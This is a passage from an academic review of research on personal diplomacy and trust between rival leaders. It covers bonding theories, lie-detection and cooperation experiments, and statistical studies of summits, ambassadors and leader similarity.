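These results undermine Holmes's mechanism more than his conclusion, because people may still learn about intentions in person by another route. But if they do so by reasoning about the other person's thoughts, their existing beliefs about an enemy can bias them, and a good liar can mislead them. A leader also has a much harder task than the volunteers, who had to say why a hand was turning, not whether a government will keep a treaty for ten years. Holmes and Wheeler (2019), in *Social bonding in diplomacy*, restate one of Holmes's qualifications, that people read specific intentions more accurately than vague ones. A leader's plan to sign next week may therefore show in his face even when his general attitude to the rival does not.

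Holmes's theory would be in doubt if leaders who had met their rivals judged them no more accurately than analysts did who had read the same documents but had not met them. Laboratory findings give some reason to expect that result, since people who try to spot lies by watching the speaker generally do only slightly better than chance.

Todd Hall and Keren Yarhi-Milo make a more modest claim in *The Personal Touch* (2012). They argue that leaders treat their impressions from meeting a counterpart as credible evidence of his sincerity and adjust policy to fit. Yarhi-Milo's later work adds that leaders give such impressions extra weight because they are vivid. The theory doesn't require leaders to be good judges, so Neville Chamberlain's confidence in Hitler's word in 1938 fits it as well as any diplomatic success does. Records showing that leaders changed their assessments only after the rival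 had acted, whatever they had thought of him in person, would count against the theory.

If Hall and Yarhi-Milo are right and Holmes is wrong, personal meetings can change policy without improving leaders' judgement. Summits would then help only where leaders had been too suspicious before they met.

### Why some meetings go well

Wheeler concedes that his book can't predict which leaders will bond. To explain why some do and others don't, he and Holmes borrowed a theory from the American sociologist Randall Collins, who regards everyday encounters as small rituals. Collins thinks a ritual succeeds only if people are physically together, have a barrier between them and outsiders, attend to the same thing and share a mood. Attention and mood then strengthen each other until the participants feel what Émile Durkheim, writing about religious ceremonies, called "collective effervescence", the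 excitement of thinking and feeling the same thing at once. They come away with confidence, enthusiasm and a sense of belonging together.

In Holmes and Wheeler's adaptation of the theory to diplomacy, the shared focus is the security dilemma. Both leaders must see that their own side has helped to cause the conflict, and each must know that the other sees it. The shared mood is Wheeler's third step, in which leaders humanise each other and identify with each other's interests. The barrier to outsiders can be subtle, as two leaders may shut out the interpreters and note-takers sitting beside them. It was more obvious in 2018, when Kim Jong-un and the South Korean president, Moon Jae-in, spent half an hour alone on a bench at Panmunjom.

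If the focus or the mood is missing, the meeting may leave both people bored or tired. Worse, one leader may dominate the other. After the Vienna summit of 1961, John F. Kennedy said that Nikita Khrushchev had "just beat the hell out of me". The two men learned more about each other's positions, but the meeting still did harm. Holmes and Wheeler think that Khrushchev's dominance there contributed significantly to his decision to send nuclear missiles to Cuba.

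Holmes and Wheeler cite a study of 1,100 four-minute speed dates as quantitative support. Daniel McFarland and his colleagues found that the way couples talked helped explain whether they felt a connection, even after accounting for who they were. Dates tended to go well when the conversation centred on the woman and the man expressed sympathy and appreciation. Traits such as height also mattered a good deal. The study is fairly weak evidence about summits, because speed daters are usually strangers who hope for a match, whereas rival leaders have a history and conflicting interests. When Holmes and Wheeler wrote, nobody had directly applied Collins's model to diplomacy.

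Holmes and Wheeler raise the problem of reverse causation. Leaders are more likely to meet when a deal is already close, and Kim and Moon may have walked off together because they already got on. Holmes and Wheeler suggest following relationships from one meeting to the next in declassified transcripts. The theory may also be circular, because leaders who treat each other's interests as their own have already formed much of the bond that this ingredient is meant to explain. In a fair test, researchers would judge whether the ingredients were present without knowing how the relationship turned out. The theory predicts a bond whenever all four ingredients are present, so several meetings that had them but produced no bond would count against it.

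Evidence that bonds can form at a distance would also cast doubt on the need to meet in person. Collins doubts that video calls can create the same energy as meetings in person. Holmes and Wheeler suggest reasons why they might not, including that a call usually shows only the head and that a leader can't be sure who is off camera. They leave open whether the letters Kennedy and Khrushchev exchanged during the Cuban missile crisis repaired some of the damage from their Vienna summit.

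Conflicting interests may prevent a bond however well the meeting goes. Holmes and Wheeler repeat a joke attributed to the emperor Charles V, that he and his cousin Francis I were in perfect accord over Milan: "he wants Milan, and so do I". Vladimir Putin said in 2013 that he and Obama understood each other's arguments and simply didn't agree. Reagan and Gorbachev also disagreed at first, but over several meetings they came to see that both wanted security. Holmes and Wheeler do not settle whether leaders whose basic aims are opposed can bond at all.

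### Faked bonds

Both leaders can engage in the "fake bonding" that Wheeler and Holmes describe. If both are pretending and each suspects the other, neither gains anything. Wheeler credits Holmes with the idea that two leaders who each know the other is pretending may become sincere over time.

When one leader fakes friendship well, his sincere partner sees much the same things as in a real friendship. Bonded trust makes the partner more vulnerable, because once he has stopped calculating the risk of betrayal, he has little reason to look for signs of it. A leader can also understand a rival's fears without being kind to him. Holmes and Wheeler note that an aggressive state may use empathy to weaken its opponent. They also cite psychological research on people with narcissistic personality disorder, who can work out what someone else is thinking but struggle to feel what that person feels.

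Wheeler's theory contains a partial safeguard. He holds that governments can keep planning for betrayal while their leaders trust each other, so a leader could accept his counterpart's word and still keep the inspectors in place. That would limit the damage from a faked bond, but it would also make a genuine one less useful.

### Leaders disposed to trust

Some of the apparent effect of a meeting may come from the dispositions of the people who chose to hold it. The political scientist Eric Uslaner distinguished generalised trust, the belief that people outside one's own community may well be trustworthy, from particularised trust, which is confined to a narrow group. In *Trust in International Cooperation* (2012), Brian Rathbun used this distinction to explain American disputes over the League of Nations, the United Nations and NATO. He argued that politicians with generalised trust expected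 others to return cooperation, and so were readier to bind their country to other states in advance.

In Kydd's terms, a leader who trusts people in general begins with a higher estimate that the rival is trustworthy, before seeing any evidence. This could matter a great deal, given how much initial trust affected cooperation in the Purdue experiment. But general trust does not help the leader tell a trustworthy rival from a dangerous one, and it may make the leader easier to deceive.

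Holmes and Wheeler use generalised trust to explain why some leaders have security dilemma sensibility and others lack it. Wheeler mentions two further traits in his reply to his reviewers. Leaders who closely monitor the impression they make should be quicker to notice that their own actions frighten a rival, and those who rely on intuition should be more willing to act on that insight before they have proof. Reagan wrote in his memoirs that he had long believed he could break down mistrust if he could get a Soviet leader alone in a room and convince him that America had no designs on his country.

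Yarhi-Milo asks whether this sensibility is a fixed trait or something leaders learn on the job. If they learn it, bonds should form more often between veterans than between newcomers, which researchers could check. Researchers could also test Rathbun's view if they measured a politician's trust independently of his foreign policy. The view would lose support if politicians who trust people in general were no more willing than others to take a risk on the same rival, given the same evidence.

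### Respect and status

A leader may believe everything his rival says and still refuse a good agreement because he finds it humiliating. Reinhard Wolf argued in *Respect and Disrespect in International Politics* (2011) that governments want others to acknowledge the standing they think they deserve, both for its own sake and for the advantages it brings. In *Status Seekers* (2010), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko found that China and Russia after the Cold War were more willing to help with international problems when they expected it to raise their prestige. They drew on social identity theory, the idea that people take part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to and want those groups to compare well with others.

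The payoffs from the previous section show how disrespect can block a deal that would benefit both sides. In the ordinary rivalry, mutual cooperation was worth 4 to each state, and exploiting a cooperative rival was worth 3. Suppose an offer insults one government, and its leaders count the insult as a loss of 2. Mutual cooperation is now worth only 2 to them, so they would rather defect even if they were certain the other side would cooperate. An offer with the same practical terms and no insult would change their minds, but better evidence of the rival's honesty would not.

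Showing respect is therefore a different task for a negotiator from providing reassurance. It may be easier, because consulting a rival early or meeting it as an equal often requires giving up little except pride. But recognizing a rival's status strains relations with allies who object, and if two states both want the highest status, only one can have it. Governments can also pretend to feel slighted to get better terms, so a complaint alone doesn't show that the grievance is real. The theory would look weak if governments regularly accepted demeaning terms whenever the material gains were large enough, or if more respectful treatment never led them to accept terms they had already rejected.

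### From two leaders to two states

All these theories are about individuals, but states have to carry out the agreements, which creates an aggregation problem. Stein objects that Wheeler leaves out armies and bureaucracies, which may have a veto and tend to read a rival's signals differently than political leaders do. Yarhi-Milo more specifically criticizes Wheeler's chapter on how trust between leaders might grow into trust between whole communities, finding that its theory and evidence cover only the two leaders.

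In reply, Wheeler points to a leader's "capacity" to deliver on his promises, which Sharif lacked because he could not persuade his own army to trust Vajpayee. This describes the problem well but doesn't solve it, as Wheeler more or less admits when he calls a solution "the holy grail" of the field. There would be solid evidence of aggregation if officials who had never met the rival leader came to trust him more because of what their own leader reported, before the rival had done anything new to earn it.

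Trust between leaders may also not survive a change of government. Holmes and Wheeler cite the dispute over whether NATO would expand into Eastern Europe. Gorbachev believed Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, had promised him it would not. Later American officials either did not share that understanding or chose not to honour it.

Collins's theory suggests that bonding and aggregation may conflict. Keeping outsiders away is supposed to help two leaders bond, but the outsiders then miss the experience that produced the trust. Jervis observed that powerful figures who had no part in a summit may become its strongest critics. A leader who brings his generals into the room may find it harder to form a friendship there, but he will have less to explain when he gets home.

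## Laboratory experiments on talking, trusting and detecting lies

Leaders tend to meet when a deal is already close, so it is hard to tell whether meeting helped produce the deal. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding at random who may talk. If the talkers then cooperate more, the talking is the likely reason. The subjects are mostly students playing for small sums, but experimenters can change one condition at a time, which historians cannot.

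### Talking before the choice

Many of these experiments use social dilemmas, games like the Prisoner's Dilemma but often with more than two players. In some sessions the players talk before they choose. What they say isn't binding, so by Fearon's logic it is cheap talk and selfish players should ignore it.

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments and found that players cooperated much more when they could communicate. Pure self-interest usually failed to explain the results, and larger money stakes had the opposite effect from the one it would predict.

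Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of how much communication increases cooperation. The average effect was 1.01 standard deviations. If cooperation followed a bell curve, the average player who could talk would cooperate more than about 84% of those who could not. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and 0.46 for written messages, and it was stronger in larger groups. Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, in *Institutions and Cooperation*, later found that communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what players did) raised cooperation more than the other features of the games they compared.

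Why talking increases cooperation matters for diplomacy. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) tested three explanations. Players who have talked may feel closer to each other. They may be able to tell whether their partner is cooperative, and act accordingly. Or they may make promises that they then dislike breaking. Promises mattered, but most of the increase in cooperation came from players recognising what their partner was like. This is good laboratory support for Holmes's view that people learn something real about each other in person, although it does not show how. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri thinks that conversation brings social norms to mind, such as keeping one's word. *I Cannot Cheat On You After We Talk* contrasts her explanation with the older idea that talking creates empathy.

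*Communication, commitment, and deception in social dilemmas* describes an experiment in which strangers made public statements before playing an indefinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Some forms of communication did not increase cooperation or even reduced it. Cooperation suffered when players could publicly commit themselves to an action, which surprised the experimenters. A public declaration to strangers is more like a communiqué than a conversation, so the result is a reason not to expect much from joint statements alone.

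The advantage of meeting in person may also have shrunk since the older studies. Abatayo, Lynham and Sherstyuk (2015) found in *Facebook-to-Facebook* that online chat and posts in Facebook groups were just as effective as face-to-face communication. In an earlier experiment, Jeannette Brosig and her colleagues (2003) found that groups who talked by video conference cooperated nearly as well as groups around a table, while those with only an audio link did worse. These results count against Collins's doubts about video calls, at least where people need to agree on a simple plan, but they don't show that two leaders could form a close bond on a screen.

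### How far strangers trust each other

The trust game measures how much people will risk on someone else's honesty. Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced it in *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History* (1995). They gave each of 32 senders $10 and let them send any part of it to an anonymous stranger in another room. The experimenters tripled the money sent, and the stranger could then return any amount. A selfish receiver would keep everything, so a sender who expected this would send nothing.

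Thirty of the 32 senders sent money. They sent $5.16 on average and got back $4.66, so trust was common but slightly unprofitable. Noel Johnson and Alexandra Mislin (2011) later combined results from 162 versions of the game, with more than 23,000 participants. Senders sent about half of their money, and receivers returned about 37% of what they received. With the usual tripling of the amount sent, senders got back about $1.10 for each dollar.

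People therefore start with a fair amount of trust in strangers, about as much as the strangers deserve. But the game shows little about trust between enemies, since a sender has no reason to think the person in the other room means harm. Some senders may also be generous or enjoy a gamble, in which case the money they send overstates their trust.

### Playing against a catastrophe

In 2008, Manfred Milinski and his colleagues designed an experiment that more closely resembles a shared threat. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each, and in each of ten rounds every player secretly puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, there is a probability, known to the players, that disaster strikes and they lose everything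 they kept.

A player who pays a fair share of €20 keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody pays, each player can expect to keep €36 when the chance of disaster is 10%, €20 when it is 50% and only €4 when it is 90%. At 90%, all six players are therefore far better off if the group reaches the target, but only five of ten groups did. One of ten succeeded at 50%, and none at 10%. Even a grave and well-understood danger did not ensure cooperation, because each player could hope that the others would pay.

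Players could not talk in that game. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players could tell each other how they felt and what outcome they expected. Talking led to better results, even in culturally mixed groups. It kept cooperative players going after the group had fallen behind, but had no effect on genuine free riders. In the terms of Kydd's model, talking reassured trustworthy players without converting untrustworthy ones.

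Talking helped much less when players did not know the threshold at which disaster would begin. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let groups of ten exchange proposals and pledges before they contributed. When the players knew the threshold, they nearly always avoided disaster or came close to doing so. When they knew only the range in which it lay, they still proposed ambitious goals, but their cooperation collapsed. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be did not have this effect.

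An invented example shows why. Suppose that ten players will each lose €15 if their joint contributions fall below 150 units, and that a unit costs €1. If the others' pledges bring the total to 149, the last player will pay €1 to avoid losing €15. Now suppose that the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 with equal probability. One more unit cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the player who pays for it and €1.50 to the group. The uncertainty has turned an assurance game into a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would like the group to contribute more but each would rather hold back.

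In a follow-up, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg calculated how much uncertainty would stop players from cooperating. Much as predicted, players cooperated when the range of possible tipping points was narrow and stopped once it passed a fairly sharp dividing line. Governments facing existential threats rarely know how much warming would be too much, or how capable an AI system would have to be to pose a danger. Trust could help them only if it made them willing to pay for something that mostly benefits others. A joint scientific estimate of where the danger begins could change what it is in their interest to do.

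According to the Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection*, players in one of Milinski's later experiments cooperated less when they had to wait several weeks for their reward, and less still when the benefit went to future generations.

### Groups and the people who speak for them

Most of the subjects so far acted for themselves, but negotiators act for governments. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in games where players' interests partly conflicted. It found that groups generally competed more than individuals did, and attributed this to greater fear and greed. In Kydd's notation, fear concerns the loss from being exploited (P − S) and greed the gain from exploiting someone else (T − R).

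The gap between groups and individuals was wider when the two sides could talk freely. Conversation therefore seems to help groups less than individuals, and Balliet's large average may overstate its effect between states. The gap was also wider when group members had to reach a joint decision and when the two sides' interests conflicted severely, as those of rival governments usually do.

The gap between groups and individuals was narrower when the experimenters had the opponent reciprocate, as Tit for Tat does. This fits a 2023 paper by David Cooper and John Kagel, quoted on the blog Healthcare Economist, in which two-person teams and individuals played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with no fixed end. The teams learned to cooperate faster than the individuals, and their cooperation was more stable. Each side could see exactly what the other had done. Groups may distrust what a rival says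 but still respond well to one that reliably reciprocates, which favours Axelrod's reciprocity over friendly words.

In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion*, Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues (2016) tested negotiators who answer to voters. They ran the catastrophe game three times in a row, with a 90% chance of disaster and 630 players in all. In one version, six people played for themselves. In another, 18 people formed six "countries" of three, and one member of each played with all three members' money while the other two watched.

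The experimenters picked the first representatives at random, so they were no more selfish by nature than anyone else. Yet only five of the 15 groups with representatives reached the target in the first game, compared with nine of the 15 groups whose members played for themselves. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance, but the representatives also contributed significantly less. This is probably because people feel they have to be tough when they act for others and know those others are watching.

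After the first game, voters re-elected representatives who had contributed less than those they voted out, and most selfish representatives stayed selfish once re-elected. This strategy often worked, because the other countries' representatives preferred making up the shortfall to losing everything. They covered it in four groups in the first game and in ten in the third. Milinski and colleagues call this extortion, although it needs no spoken threat. It is riskier between two states than among six, because if both hold out, no other state can cover the shortfall.

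These results give some support to Holmes and Wheeler's idea that leaders bond more easily when outsiders are not watching. They also show why a private bond may not change policy. A negotiator who trusts his counterpart may still bargain hard because the people who can replace him want him to.

### Detecting lies

Meeting a rival in person is very useful to leaders if they can tell whether the rival is lying. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people judged whether others were lying. In a typical experiment, the judge watched strangers who each spoke for about a minute. Half of the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Judges were right 54% of the time on average, and they correctly classified 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies.

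The table gives averages from different sets of studies, so small differences between its rows may have other causes.

| Who judged, and how | Correct judgments | Statements judged truthful |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the speaker but heard nothing | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Heard the speaker but saw nothing | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Both saw and heard the speaker | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Talked with the speaker | 52.3% | 65.3% |
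| Watched the speaker talk with someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Had no relevant expertise | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Had relevant expertise, such as police officers | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Judges who could see but not hear the speaker detected lies hardly better than chance. In experiments that directly compared ways of presenting the same statements, people who read a transcript did about as well as those who saw and heard the speaker. This casts some doubt on Holmes's claim that meetings reveal more than letters. Talking with the speaker made people more inclined to believe him but, in controlled comparisons, did not make them significantly more accurate. Experts were no better than other people when both judged the same statements.

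Some features of summits make it harder to judge whether a leader is lying. In experiments that varied preparation, judges were slightly worse at spotting planned lies than unplanned ones, and leaders prepare their assurances carefully. Speakers with a strong reason to be believed also looked less honest whether or not they were lying, so an honest leader who badly needs a rival's trust may look dishonest.

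Training leaders to watch for the right signs of lying would probably help little. *Why do lie-catchers fail* (2011) found that people struggle to detect lies mainly because liars give few useful signs away, rather than because people rely on the wrong ones.

Bayes' theorem shows how little one impression should change a government's mind. Suppose it starts with a trust of 0.4, and that trustworthy and untrustworthy leaders come across as honest as often as truths and lies did in these experiments, or 61% and 53% of the time. If the rival leader seems honest, trust should rise to

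(0.4 × 0.61) / (0.4 × 0.61 + 0.6 × 0.53) ≈ 0.43

If he seems dishonest, trust should fall to about 0.36. He would have to seem honest eight times to raise trust as far as the tank withdrawal did in the earlier example, and 23 times to pass the 0.94 threshold for cooperating without verification. Even these counts are optimistic, since a practised liar who fools someone at the first meeting will probably fool them at the eighth.

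The example may still overstate the value of the meeting, because it treats seeming honest as evidence of being trustworthy. A leader can sincerely promise to keep an agreement and later change his mind or lose office. An untrustworthy leader can also tell the truth throughout a summit if nobody asks about what he is hiding.

### Do leaders have more to go on?

Leaders are in a better position than these judges because they meet repeatedly, know the history of the dispute and can compare what they hear with intelligence reports. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the speaker and judge already knew each other, and they acknowledge that judges in experiments have no time to gather other information. When people describe how they discovered a real lie, they say they learned of it days, weeks or months later from physical evidence or other people, and they rarely mention the liar's behaviour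 at the time.

Familiarity with a speaker helps people detect lies slightly better. People who had already seen a speaker were right about 56% of the time, compared with 52% for those who had not, but they were also more inclined to believe him. According to Bond and DePaulo, even long-term acquaintances score within a few points of chance. Context and intelligence are more promising ways to detect lies, but a government can have both without its leader having good personal relationships. A meeting adds most when the leader asks questions whose answers his intelligence services can check afterwards.

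Another reply is that most experiments contain an unnatural number of lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses Bond and DePaulo's data with this problem in mind. Bond and DePaulo estimated that accuracy would be about 60% where nearly everyone told the truth and 48% where nearly everyone lied. But the higher accuracy would not by itself make an impression of honesty more informative, because the calculation above depends on how much more often truths seem honest than lies do, and accounts for the share of untrustworthy leaders separately.

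A better objection is that experimenters usually tell people to lie, including people who hate doing so, which removes any link between a person's character and his honesty. The players in He and colleagues' experiment chose what to promise and whether to keep it. That may be why they learned something about their partners by talking, even though people are so poor at detecting lies. A cooperative person may show that he is cooperative by what he offers or declines to promise, even if his face reveals nothing. Political leaders, however, have had much more practice than students at seeming agreeable to people whose interests they oppose.

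### What carries over from students to statesmen

Student samples are a smaller problem for research on lie detection than for other subjects, because researchers also tested 2,842 police officers, judges and other professionals and found them little or no better than students. There is more reason for caution with trust games, because Johnson and Mislin found that students returned less money than other people did. Experiments on students may therefore make strangers look less trustworthy than they are.

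Few of these experiments include anything like enmity. Two students at the same university usually have no quarrel, and Bond and DePaulo suggest that people may more readily believe others who resemble them. Rival leaders may therefore be less gullible than the judges in these studies, but harder to reassure. A leader who holds Holsti's bad faith model of a rival could dismiss the kind of conversation that brings students together.

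The effect of the stakes is more predictable. A student who trusts the wrong partner loses a few euros, whereas a government could lose its means of defence, so a government needs more confidence in its partner before it cooperates. A conversation that changes a student's choice may therefore leave a government's unchanged, even if both learn the same amount from it, so the size of Balliet's effect is a poor guide to what a summit can achieve. Barrett and Dannenberg's result should carry over better because it depends mainly on incentives. A government that does not know where the danger begins has the same reason to hold back as a student does, and raising the stakes for everyone would not remove that reason.

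## Statistical studies and surveys of leaders and diplomats

Researchers who study real governments can't randomly assign leaders to meet their rivals, so they have to rely on meetings that leaders chose to hold. Because leaders tend to meet when a deal is already close, these meetings can seem to produce agreements even if they have no effect.

Comparing rivals whose leaders meet with those whose leaders don't can be misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 pairs of rival governments are considering an agreement. In 50 pairs, interests have converged, and the governments will agree 80% of the time whether or not their leaders meet. The other 50 pairs will agree 10% of the time, also regardless of meetings. Officials arrange summits for 40 of the promising pairs and 10 of the unpromising ones. Of the 50 pairs that meet, 33 will reach agreement, compared with 12 of the 50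 that don't. Summits appear to nearly triple the chance of a deal, although they have no effect in this example.

The bias can also run the other way. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, points out that states choose negotiations that are likely to succeed, but also negotiate when an impending threat makes it necessary. If leaders met mainly in emergencies, their meetings would seem to cause trouble. To avoid this bias, a researcher needs a change in diplomatic contact that is unrelated to how well the two governments are getting on.

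### When an embassy loses its ambassador

Malis found such a change in the way the State Department staffs its embassies. American ambassadors usually serve for about three years, and there is almost always a gap before the next one arrives. He could not just compare years with and without a gap, because the US government may withdraw an ambassador in protest or hurry to fill a post when it expects a crisis. He therefore used each ambassador's arrival date to predict when that ambassador would leave. Someone who arrived in 1990 would probably leave in about 1993, whatever was happening by then.

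His sample for conflict had 6,279 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1960 and 2010. It included only countries with normal diplomatic relations with the United States. A change of ambassador raised the chance of a new militarised dispute with the United States by 2.2 percentage points that year. In a militarised dispute, one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, short of war. American exports to the country also fell by about 10% when the ambassador changed.

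The effect on disputes is large, given that disputes began in only about 1% of years without a change of ambassador. But the estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from almost no effect to more than four percentage points, because disputes began in only 86 of the country-years in the sample. A causal reading is more plausible because the effect appeared three years after an ambassador's arrival but not after two or four.

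Malis attributes the effect to ambassadors' influence in Washington. An ambassador usually cares more than anyone else in the American government about good relations with the host country, and an acting official has less power to defend them. The host government knows this, so it has less reason to rely on the embassy's promises. For example, after talks with Canada over salmon stalled in 1994, Ambassador James Blanchard persuaded the White House to limit the American catch. He left in 1996, and the post stayed empty into the following year. In May 1997, the Canadian coast guard began seizing American fishing boats.

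Personal rapport plays a larger part in Malis's Egyptian case. Lucius Battle arrived in Cairo as ambassador in September 1964. In December, before he had a substantive meeting with President Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt shot down an American oil company's plane. Battle later got to know Nasser well and regularly explained hostile remarks in Congress or the American press before Nasser could answer them. He recalled that this "worked, at least for a while". The statistics can't show how much of an ambassador's value comes from such relationships and how much from influence at home, knowledge of the country or simply paying attention to it.

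Trust has a larger role in David Lindsey's book on ambassadors. *Delegated diplomacy* (Wiseman, 2025) places the book in a growing literature on the value of diplomacy. Lindsey argues that a government can believe an ambassador who sympathises with it, because he has less reason to mislead it. On this account, the ambassador's credibility comes from his known sympathies and does not require personal friendship.

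### What diplomats and politicians infer

Contact may change what governments believe about each other without leading to any agreement. For his 2017 book *Diplomacy*, Robert Trager studied the Confidential Print, documents that the British Foreign Office circulated within the government. He coded the conclusions that British officials drew about other states' intentions between 1855 and 1914, along with their reasons. Officials often relied on private conversations with foreign diplomats, which suggests that they took such talk seriously. But reporting conversations is part of a diplomat's job, so an archive of diplomats' reports probably exaggerates how much governments learned this way. Officials may also have been wrong to believe what they heard.

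In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon tested how politicians read signals. They presented current and former members of Israel's parliament with a hypothetical crisis and varied what the other side did. Public threats and military mobilisation both made the politicians think the other side was more likely to stand firm. How credible they found these signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, but not on their military or political experience.

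This is one of the few experiments on people who might actually make such decisions. It suggests that a government's response to a signal depends partly on who is in office. If the same is true of friendly gestures, experience alone will not teach a suspicious leader to recognise them. But the signals in the experiment showed willingness to fight, and Yoder argues that peaceful intent is harder to prove, so reassurance may not work as well. The politicians also never met the leader they were judging, so the experiment can't test Hall and Yarhi-Milo's theory that leaders treat personal impressions as evidence.

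### When leaders change

If cooperation depends on ties between leaders, it should suffer when one of them leaves office. Fiona McGillivray and Alastair Smith proposed a reason why it might sometimes improve. A government can punish a foreign leader rather than his country by refusing to cooperate with him after he cheats, then resuming cooperation with his successor. Democratic leaders have more to fear from this because voters can remove a leader whose cheating has lost them the benefits of cooperation.

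In a 2004 article on trade, McGillivray and Smith found that leadership changes in autocracies considerably altered trade between states, while those in democracies had little effect. A relationship with an autocrat may therefore matter more while he is in power and be harder to replace afterwards. The finding is only indirect evidence about trust, though, because a new autocrat often depends on different supporters, who may want to trade with different countries.

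Later work suggests that changes of leader in democracies matter too, at least for conflict. *Same as the Old Boss?*, by Wu, Licht and Wolford, argues that a new leader has reason to build a reputation by bluffing about how far he will go. This "turnover trap" tempts both him and his rivals to take steps that make war more likely. An early meeting could help if it reduced the uncertainty about him, but a leader who is bluffing in public will probably also bluff in private.

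There is good evidence that it matters who leads a country. Bertoli, Dafoe and Trager (2024), in *Leader age and international conflict*, compared countries where the older candidate narrowly won an election with countries where the younger candidate did. The result of a very close election is nearly random, so the two groups of countries should otherwise be similar. Countries were much less likely to engage in military conflict when the older candidate won. This undermines the view that leaders merely carry out their country's interests, but it is not evidence about leaders' relationships with each other.

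### Leaders with similar lives

No large data set records whether two leaders trust each other, so some researchers measure how similar their backgrounds are instead. Psychologists have found that people tend to trust those who resemble them. *Leader similarity and international conflict* (DiLorenzo and Rooney, 2025) compared pairs of leaders between 1946 and 2004 on 58 traits and experiences. Countries whose leaders had more in common were less likely to have militarised disputes with each other, including the most serious ones. Leaders acquire most of these traits before they take office, so the disputes are unlikely to have caused the differences.

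In *Leader Similarity and International Sanctions*, Gutmann, Langer and Neuenkirch (2025) used the same measure to study sanctions from 1970 to 2004. They excluded United Nations and European Union sanctions, over which a single leader has limited influence. The chance that one country had sanctions against another in a given year was 13.0% for the least similar leaders and 4.9% for the most similar. Their strictest tests followed the same pairs of countries over time, so a lasting feature such as a common language can't explain the result.

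Similarity mattered most when at least one of the governments was an autocracy, as is the case in American dealings with China or Russia. But according to the University of Hamburg's *New Study on Sanctions* (2026), it mattered less in cases involving security or conflict, which are the closest to existential threats.

Similar leaders may also like each other more. Gutmann and colleagues cite an experiment on ethnic favouritism in the United States and Germany, in which 80% of the bias came from preference and only 20% from expecting members of one's own group to be more trustworthy. Events in the target country could also produce the same pattern. A general who overthrows an elected lawyer has less in common with most foreign leaders than the lawyer did, and his coup invites sanctions. Similarity had its strongest effect on sanctions meant to promote democracy or human rights, where this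 problem is likely to be worst. The researchers control for political conditions in the target country, but only for those of the previous year.

Even if similarity creates trust, the trust may be misplaced. Neuenkirch gives Gerhard Schröder of Germany and Vladimir Putin as an example of two very similar leaders. In 2004, Schröder said he was convinced that Putin was a flawless democrat.

### What visits do at home and abroad

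The clearest effects of leaders' visits are on domestic politics and public opinion. Malis and Smith (2020) studied meetings between American presidents and foreign leaders from 1960 to 2013, and found that a meeting greatly reduced the foreign leader's risk of losing office. They argue that meetings signal the leader's strength to opponents at home. Few of the visits took place in the same year as a militarised dispute, so most of the evidence comes from calmer relationships.

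Benjamin Goldsmith, Yusaku Horiuchi and Kelly Matush studied how a foreign leader's visit affects public opinion in the host country. They used polls that happened to be under way when the leader arrived, and compared people interviewed just before the visit began with people interviewed just after. Across 86 visits and 32,456 respondents, approval of the visiting leader rose by about two percentage points. The timing of an interview has nothing to do with a person's views, so this is strong evidence that the visits caused the rise. This small rise may make it slightly easier for the host government to sign an agreement, but the polls did not measure what the two leaders thought of each other.

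Roseanne McManus (2018) found that a smaller state was less likely to be targeted in a militarised dispute after a visit from the leader of a major power that supported it. Potential attackers were presumably responding to the public show of support, which requires no trust between rivals.

Because of these benefits, a rival's willingness to meet is weaker evidence of his goodwill. A leader who expects a summit to strengthen his position at home has a reason to attend whether or not he intends to cooperate. Agreeing to meet him may also be a real concession, because the meeting itself could benefit him.

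### Counting meetings between rivals

In *Summit Meetings*, Druckman and Wallensteen (2017) counted 104 meetings between American presidents and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014, and compared the number each year with the number of wars either country was fighting. After the Cold War, the leaders met more often in years with more wars, but wars did not become less frequent after the meetings. Druckman and Wallensteen concluded that wars prompt summits, which do little to reduce wars.

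This is weak evidence against personal diplomacy. The two countries were fighting other opponents, and a president could build trust with his Russian counterpart without ending either country's wars elsewhere. The count also gives a ten-minute conversation between Obama and Putin the same weight as three days of talks in Tehran in 1943. Druckman and Wallensteen chose not to study trust because they saw no easy way to measure it from records of events. They also left open whether summits lead to arms control treaties.

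Their figures do show that frequent contact is a poor measure of trust. American presidents met Gorbachev an average of 1.7 times a year, but met Putin and Dmitri Medvedev 3.7 times a year up to 2014, when relations were much worse than at the end of Gorbachev's rule. Many of the later meetings took place at regular gatherings, such as the G20, that the leaders would have attended anyway.

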